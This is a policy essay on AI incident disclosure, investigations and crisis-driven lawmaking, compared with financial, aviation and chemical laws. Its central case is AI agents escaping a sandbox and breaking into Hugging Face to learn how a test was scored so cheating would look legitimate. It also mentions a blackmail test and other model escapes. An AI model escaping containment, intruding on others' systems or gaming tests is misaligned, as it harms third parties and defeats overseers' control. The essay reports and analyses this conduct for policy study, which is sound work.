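Suppose two developers have models that misbehave in 2 percent of tests. One runs 1,000 tests and publishes every failure, so it reports about 20. The other runs 50, sees one failure and doesn't publish it. A legislator who compared their public records would conclude that the first developer's models were more dangerous.

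According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had publicly disclosed containment failures when the breach became news. Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Mistral and the Chinese developers had disclosed none, though they may have had some. Anthropic found its three break-ins only by searching old records after OpenAI came forward, so a company that never searched might not know about its own.

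Criminologists use the term "dark figure" for crimes that never enter the official record, and *Deviant Machines* (2026) applies it to AI incidents. Even a developer that wants to disclose everything can miss a lot. OpenAI's monitors covered only 20 percent of samples in the runs behind two of its reported cases. OpenAI staff traced the activity that led to the breach back to May 2026, but a dataset from the research group Transluce shows agent activity as early as March, and possibly November 2025.

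*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) analysed 336 public records of failures by AI agents. The type of disclosure accounted for much of the apparent pattern in the incidents' outcomes and the agents' autonomy. Its compilers therefore warn against treating the records as failure rates. They work for a company that sells security products for agents, which would give them a reason to play up the number of failures, not to caution people about it.

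AI companies can usually keep test incidents private without breaking the law. *Explainer-Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) found no broad US requirement to disclose dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm. Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and every state requires notice of certain leaks of personal data. A company that sees something alarming in a test may have no clear duty to tell anyone if no data leaked and no investor or consumer was harmed.

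### The victim went first

OpenAI did not get to choose whether the public would learn of the Hugging Face breach, because Hugging Face announced it on July 16, three days after the attack ended. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer asking whether the intruder had reached its data. An internal monitoring tool raised an alert on July 19, and the next day OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible. On July 21, OpenAI wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally", but did not mention that the alert came after Hugging Face's announcement.

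If Hugging Face had not noticed the intrusion, OpenAI might still have found and disclosed it. The day before, OpenAI had disclosed a separate sandbox escape in which an unreleased model posted to GitHub. But OpenAI would have controlled when the intrusion became public and how it was first described, as Anthropic did with the Mythos Preview escape.

OpenAI also faced pressure to say more because the incident had a victim. In late July, Hugging Face published a 23-page technical account, while OpenAI added seven bullet points to its earlier post, as Forlini (2026) reported in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. Hugging Face's account was not enough by itself, because only OpenAI could identify the software flaw its models had used to reach the internet. Hugging Face also had to clarify that the agents had not compromised the infrastructure of another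 company, Modal.

### What METR and Redwood could see

The outside assessment was the nearest thing the breach had to an air crash investigation, but OpenAI set its terms. OpenAI defined the period under review as June 26 to July 13, and the investigators focused on the last week. Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices. The original plan was for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice to examine more data.

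OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts, which it said were unredacted, including the models' written reasoning. It also gave them about 1.2 million entries from a message board that the agents had improvised, and they interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free computing credits. They used about $400,000 worth to have GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, analyse the records. They acknowledged that they might not have noticed if the model had misled them.

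The investigators could not question the main model, which OpenAI had shut down, or search the company's systems themselves. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, and it removed some details of how that model was trained. The investigators said OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions apart from the cuts marked in the report.

The larger gap was the assessment's scope, which excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the security compromise, the quality of OpenAI's own inquiry, its plans for repair, and whether the breach belonged to a wider pattern. So Congress could not learn from the assessment why nobody at OpenAI had noticed the breach sooner, which Representatives Ogles and Ramirez had asked in July. After the Colgan crash, by contrast, the NTSB criticised the airline's training and record-keeping as well as the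 pilots.

Outside scrutiny still changed the explanation of the incident. OpenAI had said in July that its models broke into Hugging Face to get the test answers, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, so that they could make cheating look legitimate. Lawmakers would probably not have heard this less flattering explanation from the company's first account. METR wants future investigators to have broader access, including the ability to run the models and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

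### Competing to explain a crisis

Once an incident is public, people argue about what it means. In *Crisis Exploitation* (2009), Arjen Boin, Paul 't Hart and Allan McConnell examined 15 such disputes and described three positions. Some people say the event was only an unfortunate incident. Others accept that it is serious but see it as a threat to existing arrangements, which they defend. A third group sees it as an opportunity to expose what was wrong with those arrangements. These groups are fighting over both who takes the blame and which policies change.

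All three positions appeared in 2026. President Trump's "HOAX" remark in September was an example of the first. OpenAI took the second when it called the breach unprecedented, promised better containment and argued that defenders needed its most capable models. Hawley took the third when he called OpenAI reckless. Hugging Face also took the third. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, said in OpenAI's own announcement that AI safety would not be solved by "any single company working in secret". Hugging Face's business is hosting openly shared models, so it also has a commercial interest in that lesson.

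### The charge of self-interested alarm

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, made the best-known attack on the companies' motives. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Regulatory capture means that an industry shapes regulation to its own advantage, in this case supposedly by burdening start-ups that can't afford to comply. Sacks was responding to Jack Clark's essay about his fears of AI, not to a test result, but the charge applies equally to alarming tests.

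David Sacks went further in September 2026, suggesting that Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic was "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). He also argued that companies worried about their own technology could slow down without asking for anything in return, and that product liability, rather than an approval regime, should discipline them (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Suspicion of the companies extends beyond the right. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, wants regulation but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

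Clark called the 2025 attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Amodei replied that the company's job included "speaking honestly about risks and benefits", in a statement that Market Briefs quoted. LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman also defended the company (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

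Alarming results do bring Anthropic attention and a reputation for candour, and the bill it showed lawmakers in 2026 was milder than the leading proposal, which is what a company seeking comfortable rules would want. But alarm has also caused AI companies serious trouble. Export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw a model, and OpenAI's disclosures led to a subpoena and a Senate inquiry. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reports that by October AI leaders were becoming a "monumental political liability" in Washington. These setbacks don't prove that the motives were pure, since the companies may have misjudged the reaction.

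The charge also fits some incidents much better than others. Anthropic designed and publicised the blackmail test, so its interests are a good reason to check the method. Those interests can't explain the Hugging Face breach, which the victim announced. A company can also have selfish reasons for publishing a true result, so the remedy is to give outsiders the access they need to check it, rather than to ignore what the company publishes.

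### Preparing for the next warning shot

AI safety advocates use the term "warning shot" for an incident that reveals a danger before a catastrophe, and they disagree about how much to expect from one. One camp wants bills, briefings and sympathetic legislators ready for the next incident because, as Kingdon argued, the window closes before anyone can write a good law from scratch. Some in this camp also advise giving the most publicity to incidents that support policies they already favour. They think the breach would have had more effect if the agents had disrupted a hospital or an airport, because many people regard one AI company hacking another as the industry's own problem.

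The other camp doubts that warnings produce good policy at all. In *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (2022), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that if governments could not agree to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous after a pandemic had killed millions, they were unlikely to manage the harder job of coordinating on AI. The United States did move to restrict funding for some of that research with an executive order in May 2025, more than five years after the pandemic began.

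The doubters' evidence is a good reason not to wait for an incident, but a weaker reason not to prepare for one. If a disaster happens before there is a sound proposal, lawmakers will be left with whatever proposal is available. Publicising only the convenient incidents is harder to defend, because it further filters a record that developers have already filtered. When opponents notice, they will also have some grounds for Sacks's charge.

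### Would reporting rules discourage testing?

A law that punishes companies for what they disclose could leave lawmakers knowing less. Polinsky and Shavell (2012), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, explain why with an economic model in which firms decide whether to investigate their products and then, if the law allows, whether to reveal what they found. For any given amount of knowledge, mandatory disclosure is better because consumers can use the information. But firms investigate more when disclosure is voluntary, because they can keep bad news to themselves. The benefit of that extra knowledge can sometimes outweigh the harm of letting firms withhold some of it.

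The result holds when firms face no liability or are liable only for negligence. Polinsky and Shavell find that under strict liability, where a firm pays for harm regardless of fault, firms become indifferent about revealing risks and the two disclosure rules work equally well. So the product liability that Sacks prefers could encourage or discourage candour, depending on its form. The European Union's strict liability rules take effect on December 9, 2026. However, strict liability works only if the victim can identify who caused the harm, and Hugging Face did not learn whose models had attacked it until about a week after the attack ended. A developer whose models have not been identified could escape liability by keeping quiet.

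AI companies also have reasons to test that the model leaves out, since they need to know what their systems can do. A law can weaken the incentive to avoid testing by requiring tests as well as disclosure, as the SAFE AI Act draft would. California's SB 53 is gentler in that it exempts deception that a test was designed to elicit. Under the law, a company can be fined for failing to report an incident, but not simply for having one.

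There is no good evidence yet on whether AI reporting laws reduce testing, but other fields give some cause for concern. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points to cyber insurance, where companies and insurers sometimes turn to lawyers before safety engineers and bury forensic findings that a court might treat as evidence of negligence. The people running the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, had hoped that corporations would contribute their own. After eight years they mostly had not, and the database's explanation cites the close link between recording harm and being sued for it. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) suggested protecting companies from some legal consequences of what they report, known as safe harbours, and sharing sensitive details only with trusted technical bodies.

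### Three ways of getting incidents reported

The US Institute of Medicine studied medical errors and found that it is difficult to use one reporting system both to hold people accountable and to learn from their mistakes (*Error Reporting Systems*, a chapter of *To Err Is Human*). People hide mistakes that might cost them their jobs. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) therefore proposes combining several channels for reporting AI incidents.

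| Channel | Who decides to report? | Protection for the person or company reporting | Use in existing AI laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory reporting | The developer, if it judges that an event meets the legal definition | Varies; California keeps reports out of public records | SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois' frontier AI law, EU AI Act |
| Protected confidential reporting | Anyone involved | Confidentiality and, in aviation, relief from some penalties | Only in part: SB 53 has confidential channels but offers no immunity |
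| Whistleblower protection | An individual worker | A ban on retaliation | SB 53 for some employees; EU AI Act through the EU's general whistleblower directive |

Mandatory reporting takes some of the choice away from developers, but only for incidents they detect. SB 53's 15-day clock starts when a company discovers an incident, so weak monitoring delays the deadline. The law may also miss companies that people assume it covers, because its threshold depends on the computing power used in training. In January 2026, LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* listed only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers under the Act, not Anthropic.

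Reports to the state may not reach legislators in a useful form either. California's emergency services office must send the legislature an anonymised, aggregated report once a year, starting in 2027, according to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack. Officials may pass on individual reports but don't have to. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) see the law as a way to gather evidence for later rules and want California to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

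Confidential reporting could bring in near misses that fall outside the legal definition of an incident. NASA's system for pilots is the usual model, but pilots stay anonymous there because a report could have come from any of thousands of flights. There are so few frontier AI developers that readers might soon identify a company even if its name were removed from the report.

Whistleblowers matter most when a company has decided to stay silent. In *AI risks are here*, Bracy (2026) reported Andrew Strait of the UK's AI Security Institute recalling that enough evidence to act on social media emerged only through whistleblowers and leaked or internal research. SB 53 protects employees whose work involves critical safety risks, but Tech Policy Press notes that it leaves out contractors, consultants and external auditors. The Act would therefore probably not protect outside investigators, like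 those who examined the Hugging Face breach, if they reported something the developer wanted to keep private.

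## Do laws written after dramatic events turn out well?

Scholars of financial law have argued about this for two decades, mostly over two American statutes. Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting scandals and bankruptcies at several large companies, and the Dodd–Frank Act in 2010, after the global financial crisis. One side thinks Congress legislates badly in a crisis and then cannot undo its mistakes. The other thinks a crisis is the only time the public can beat a well-organised industry, which then spends years weakening the law. The chemical, aviation and internet laws give each side some support.

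### Romano's iron law

Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, has proposed an "iron law of financial regulation", under which Congress always legislates after a financial crisis and always adds to regulation. Her explanation in *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law* (Romano, 2014) builds on Kingdon's point about ready-made proposals. Voters want action and legislators want to be re-elected, so Congress adopts such proposals before anybody knows what caused the crisis.

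Romano's main example is Sarbanes–Oxley, which required companies to have independent audit committees. In *Quack Corporate Governance* (2005), she counted four studies of whether such committees improve a company's performance, none of which had found a link. Another provision made auditors vouch for a company's internal controls, the checks that keep its accounts accurate. Congress copied it from a 1991 banking law, and according to Romano nobody analysed whether it would suit every public company. The requirement was expensive for small firms, and Congress took eight years to exempt the smallest.

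Romano later tested part of the iron law statistically in *Are There Empirical Foundations for the Iron Law of Financial Regulation?* (2024), which examined 25 important banking laws passed between 1927 and 2010. Ten of them (40 percent) passed during one of three financial crises or within two years of its end, although those periods make up about a quarter of the years. The crisis laws also regulated more heavily than the others. Conti-Brown and Ohlrogge (2022), in *Financial Crises and Legislation*, ranked laws by a different method and found that the crisis pattern fits securities laws well but banking laws much less well.

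Neither study measured whether crisis laws are worse than other laws. Romano says that heavier or more complex regulation is not necessarily bad policy, so her case against crisis laws still rests on examples such as Sarbanes–Oxley.

### Coffee's reply

John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, accepts that reform follows crashes but thinks Romano draws the wrong lesson. His paper *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012) builds on the economist Mancur Olson's theory that small, cohesive groups usually defeat large, scattered ones. Banks have this advantage over investors because they are few and rich, while investors are numerous and hard to organise. A crisis makes it worthwhile for a politician to organise investors. Once public anger fades, the industry regains the advantage, and weak rules, timid enforcement and partial repeal follow. Coffee calls this cycle the "Regulatory Sine Curve".

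Coffee's evidence in *The retreat from systemic risk regulation* (2018) comes from Dodd–Frank. When he wrote, regulators had drafted rules on bankers' incentive pay but had adopted none. Congress had also raised the size at which a bank faces the closest supervision from $50 billion to $250 billion. Coffee concedes that $50 billion was probably too low and that rushed laws can overregulate. He worries less about those mistakes because the industry has a strong incentive to get them corrected.

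Romano replies that unions, public pension funds and plaintiffs' lawyers lobby on financial law all the time, and that businesses often disagree with one another. She also sees a contradiction in Coffee's position, because agencies under the industry's influence can't be trusted to repair a flawed law. Her first point is stronger, since Coffee could answer the second by saying that the same industry pressure removes both bad rules and good ones.

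Romano expects crisis laws to last, while Coffee expects them to erode, and there are examples of both. The 1,500-hour rule for co-pilots remains in force despite strong evidence against it, while the disaster-mitigation scheme Project Impact lasted about four years. Part of the difference may be that a number in a statute stays there until Congress changes it, whereas an agency can quietly fail to write a rule.

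Romano adds that large firms may come to like a law once they have paid to comply with it, because it keeps out smaller rivals. Lloyd Blankfein, then head of Goldman Sachs, said that burdensome regulation in some cases "acts as a bit of a moat around our business". The biggest AI developers could eventually see a licensing law the same way.

Coffee also suggests why some crisis laws last. After the crash of 1929, the public knew whom it blamed, and the reforms restrained those people. In 2008, the public had only a vague idea of who was responsible, and few voters cared about systemic risk, the danger that one bank's failure will bring down others. Rules for containing an unreleased AI model have a similar weakness. They are technical, and the people who would benefit from them don't know it until a model breaks into their systems.

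### Should crisis laws expire?

Romano's remedy is a sunset clause, under which a law lapses on a set date unless Congress passes it again. She suggests a term of five or six years and would write the criteria for judging the law into it from the start. A panel of independent experts would recommend renewal, revision or repeal. If the relevant committees ignored the panel, its proposal would go automatically to a vote of the full chamber.

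Romano argues that rules written slowly by experts can also go wrong. She compares Congress with the central bankers and regulators who negotiated the Basel accords, the international rules on how much capital banks must hold. They had expertise, years to work and little press attention, but she thinks their rules made the 2008 crisis worse by encouraging banks everywhere to hold the same mortgage-related assets. If experts with plenty of time also make serious mistakes, delaying a law is not enough, and legislators also need a way to correct it.

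There is little evidence that expiry clauses work. Thirty-five states adopted them for government agencies in the late 1970s. Reviews closed some minor agencies and improved others, but many states lost enthusiasm because the reviews took time and money. Romano acknowledges that the studies are few and mostly qualitative. Coffee fears that the industry would dominate any review, because by then the public would have stopped paying attention. Romano answers that hearings in Congress are at least more visible than lobbying inside an agency.

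An expiry date also gives leverage to anyone who wants to block renewal, so it suits a law whose supporters expect to stay organised. Most of the people an AI containment rule would protect probably would not stay organised.

Choosing when an AI law should expire would also be difficult. Five years is a long time in AI, but a much shorter period might end before the regulator had finished its rules. Dodd–Frank called for 400 sets of final rules, and agencies had missed 104 deadlines by its first anniversary. A fixed review after two or three years, with expiry after five or six, would be a reasonable compromise.

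### How a vivid example spreads

A crisis law might go wrong because it was written in haste, or because the event may have given everyone a mistaken idea of the risk. In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, Kuran and Sunstein (1999) describe the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind, and explain how beliefs formed this way spread through a society. People who know little about a risk adopt the view that others seem to hold, while those with doubts keep quiet to avoid disapproval. Each person who speaks up about the danger makes it more familiar, and therefore more believable, to the next.

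Activists, companies and officials can start such a cascade deliberately. Kuran and Sunstein call these people "availability entrepreneurs", and their leading example is Lois Gibbs, who organised the residents of Love Canal. In early 1978 the Environmental Protection Agency reported that the contamination it had found there was not threatening. Local officials gave residents tables of test results without explaining them, and the residents were not reassured. In May 1980 *The New York Times* ran a front-page story about a leaked study that reported chromosome damage in 11 of 36 residents. Scientists later rejected the study, but polls that year found 80 percent of Americans wanted prompt federal action on waste dumps.

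By 1994 Congress had allocated $13.6 billion to cleaning up waste dumps like Love Canal. Kuran and Sunstein conclude that nobody has proved that Love Canal posed a significant risk to anyone, and state health researchers found no abnormal trends among its residents. But a few hundred households are too few to rule out a modest effect, and cleaning up a dump can be justified before anyone falls ill. The Environmental Protection Agency had also started drafting a law on abandoned dumps before Love Canal drew publicity in 1978, so the publicity sped up an existing plan.

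The theory explains how public alarm can diverge from the evidence, but not how often it does. Kuran and Sunstein chose three striking cases, and they admit in a footnote to exploiting their readers' availability heuristic. They also accept that a cascade can do good by forcing action on a neglected problem.

Better statistics may not help much once a cascade has begun. Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2011), in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, asked people what they would pay to eliminate a vividly described cancer risk from arsenic in water. The amount did not change when the risk varied tenfold. If legislators respond similarly, learning that Claude's 84 percent blackmail rate came from one contrived scenario might not change their minds. Kuran and Sunstein therefore want checks inside government, such as peer review, cost-benefit analysis and more protection for civil servants from public pressure.

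Those checks need people who can carry them out. Bullock argues that the federal government should start building its AI expertise now, because it cannot assemble a competent regulator in days or even months. An agency that already understood AI testing could tell Congress within a week whether an alarming result justified a new law.

### No standard response to a crisis

Governments respond to disasters in many different ways, although Romano and Coffee each describe a typical cycle. *Policy Shock* (Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues, 2017) compares what industrialised democracies did after oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises. Some governments took cosmetic measures that hid inaction. Others strengthened incentives, required more transparency, reorganised agencies or tightened standards. The editors observe that a crisis can produce new evidence or change people's values, either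 of which can justify a reform that previously seemed excessive.

The pattern is much older than modern financial regulation. *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change* (Balleisen, 2014) includes nineteenth-century mining disasters, which led to workplace safety rules, and railway accidents, after which governments required safety equipment. Because outcomes vary so much, it is more useful to ask which features help a law work well than whether crisis laws are good or bad in general.

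### Waiting for evidence on AI

In AI policy, the same dispute is about how much evidence should come before a law. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that demanding too much evidence can prevent anyone from collecting it. Companies decide what to disclose, some harms are hard to measure in a laboratory, and a system can look safe until its first disaster. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, flew nine successful missions before it broke apart on its tenth.

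Casper and colleagues distinguish two types of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, like a ban on a food ingredient. Process rules govern how developers work, like a requirement for nutrition labels. They accept that ignorance can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these produce the missing evidence. Their list of 15 process measures includes model registration, outside risk assessments, whistleblower protection and incident reports. By their count, the United States had fully adopted one of the 15 as of February 2025, a government institute for AI safety.

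People who prefer to wait have a reasonable case too. Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors wrote in 2024 that policies that commit a government heavily should require strong evidence. The investor Martin Casado wants regulators to first establish AI's marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds to that of existing computer systems. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out that nobody has past data to check estimates of catastrophic AI risk against. Romano's work strengthens the case for waiting, since a rule aimed at a misunderstood problem may be very hard to remove.

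Casper and colleagues suspect that some of these calls serve industry. They compare them with the tobacco companies' demands for more research, and note that five of the 17 authors had company ties that their article did not disclose. Readers should know about those ties, but the ties don't refute the argument. The two groups also agree more than the rhetoric suggests. Bommasani's group wanted incident reporting and monitoring too, but didn't say what regulators should do about them.

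The claim that process rules cost almost nothing is the weakest part of the case for them. Sarbanes–Oxley's provision on internal controls, a process rule, required auditors only to "attest to and report on" a company's own assessment, but the new accounting regulator turned this into a full audit. Congress and the regulator then spent years reducing the burden. A duty to assess an AI model's risks could grow in the same way, so process rules need a review date as much as bans do.

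### Ten laws compared

The table covers the main chemical, aviation and internet laws, along with the drug amendments that followed thalidomide.

| Law | Delay | Ready proposal? | Evidence before the vote | Fit | How the rules can change | Later fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug amendments (1962) | 3 months after the publicity | Yes, about prices | Birth defects abroad; near miss at home | Partial | FDA adjusts details | Still central to drug approval |
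| Superfund (1980) | 28 months | Yes, for spills | Real dump; disputed health studies | Good for clean-up | Funding ran for five years | Renewed in 1986; slow clean-ups |
| Seveso Directive (1982) | 6 years | No sign of one | The accident and its aftermath | Good, except for storage | New directives | Replaced in 1996 and 2012 |
| Right-to-know Act (1986) | 22 months after Bhopal | Yes, in state laws | Two leaks; accident figures | Partial | EPA changes the chemical list | In force; reported releases fell |
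| Federal Aviation Act (1958) | 26 months after the Grand Canyon | Yes | Collisions; years of expert reports | Partial | FAA writes rules | FAA still regulates flying |
| Airline Safety Act (2010) | 18 months | Yes, for pilots' qualifications | Full investigation | Partial; poor for 1,500 hours | FAA can lower the hours for some pilots | Hours rule survives |
| Aircraft Certification Act (2020) | 26 months after the first crash | No sign of one | Several investigations | Good for design approval | FAA rules; Congress for deadlines | In force; Congress waived one deadline |
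| Computer crime law (1984) | 16 months after *WarGames* | Yes, since 1977 | Film, real break-ins, FBI testimony | Partial | Congress must amend it | Congress broadened it; the Supreme Court narrowed it |
| Indecency provisions (1996) | No single event | Yes | Selected pictures; no hearing before the Senate vote | Poor | Congress must amend them | Supreme Court struck them down |
| Section 230 (1996) | 9 months after the Prodigy ruling | No | The published ruling | Good | Congress must amend it | In force; still disputed |

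How quickly a law passes predicts little about how well it turns out. The drug amendments passed within three months of the publicity and are still central to American medicine, while the Seveso Directive took six years and failed to cover warehouses. Good evidence helps but does not guarantee a good rule, as the 1,500-hour requirement shows.

The clearest pattern supports Romano. The three laws with no obvious ready-made proposal behind them all fit their events well, but of the seven that drew on older proposals, only Superfund did. People who draft a law after learning what went wrong can write it to address that problem, while people who already have a bill have to argue that the event proves them right.

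This pattern could easily be luck. If fit had nothing to do with ready proposals, all three laws that had them would still be among the four good fits about one time in thirty. Reclassifying a single law, such as the Federal Aviation Act, as a good fit raises that to one in twelve. The table also compares several features, any of which might have shown a pattern by chance. Whoever judges fit already knows how each law turned out. The causes may also have been easier to identify in those three cases, since investigators or a judge had explained them in public.

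The table includes only laws that passed, so it also can't show how many newly drafted bills failed while their sponsors were still working out the details. Having a proposal ready, as Kingdon advises, may help get a law passed but make it less likely to fit the problem.

Flexible rules also seem to help. The FAA could soften the 1,500-hour rule and the EPA can revise its chemical list, while the dispute over the hacking law's wording went unresolved for 35 years. But Coffee's warning applies here, because the power to correct a rule also lets an agency weaken it. The only expiry clause in the table, on Superfund's funding, had an unexpected benefit because it forced the 1986 renewal that included the right-to-know law.

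### What this suggests about four AI bills

The SAFE AI Act draft has the best chance of fitting the Hugging Face breach, because its sponsors published their outline after investigators had explained what happened. Its liability provision does fit, but the draft also includes the most ambitious substantive rules, such as limits on capability growth, and the evidence for those is much weaker. Its 18-month delay gives a regulator time to prepare, though companies can also use that time to lobby.

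The text of the AI Kill Switch Act, by contrast, predates news of the breach, and its exclusion of structured testing is the sort of mismatch that older proposals tend to have. Because the exclusion is in the statute, it is also hard for a regulator to correct.

The revised FRONTIER Act relies mostly on process rules, so it has the strongest case for passage on present evidence. Enforcement is likely to be its weak point. Bullock found that the June draft it is based on left unclear what would happen if auditors judged a company's precautions inadequate. The MONITOR Act's approval requirement is a substantive rule, so its supporters need better evidence that regulators can tell a safe model from a dangerous one.

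The three bills that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department could adapt more easily than the Kill Switch Act. An expiry clause would be easy to add to any of the four. The June draft already limited its override of state laws to three years, so its negotiators were comfortable with time limits.

### Five predictions

Unfinished bills lapse in January 2027, so these predictions apply to any later bill that keeps the same provisions.

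If a model breaks into an outside company's systems by the end of 2028, it will more likely than not be during a test or internal use, which the MONITOR Act's release-approval requirement does not cover. All the break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 happened during tests. The best objection is that Anthropic found its cases by searching test records, so break-ins during ordinary use may have gone unnoticed, and customers use models far more than testers do.

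If Congress enacts the Kill Switch Act with its testing exclusion unchanged, the next developer whose model escapes a test will argue that it had no duty to report the escape. But if the escape has a publicly known victim, the developer may report it anyway, just as OpenAI went public without any such law. In that case, nobody would have to settle what the exclusion means.

**Evaluators under the FRONTIER Act will be lenient if companies choose and pay them.** Bullock expects auditors under Illinois's law to compete to cause their clients the least trouble. If no evaluator publicly finds a major developer's safeguards inadequate in the first two years, that would suggest leniency, though it could also mean that the safeguards were good. A regulator that can revoke evaluators' licences, as the June draft proposed, might keep them honest.

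**Congress will either weaken the SAFE AI Act's limits on capability growth before passing them or drop them.** Coffee's theory predicts this, and California's SB 53 lost its audits and most of its maximum penalty before becoming law. But the leading AI bills became stricter during 2026, and some of the companies that would normally resist such limits have called for a slowdown.

**A fixed computing threshold will exclude a developer that later has a serious incident.** Both the Kill Switch Act and the July version of the FRONTIER Act set one. LawAI's list of known developers above California's threshold omitted Anthropic, which later reported three break-ins. Casper and colleagues defend such thresholds as perhaps the only workable test until governments can evaluate models themselves, and for process rules they see negligible harm in covering too many companies. Congress could therefore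 set the threshold low and let the regulator adjust it, and this prediction would then probably be wrong.
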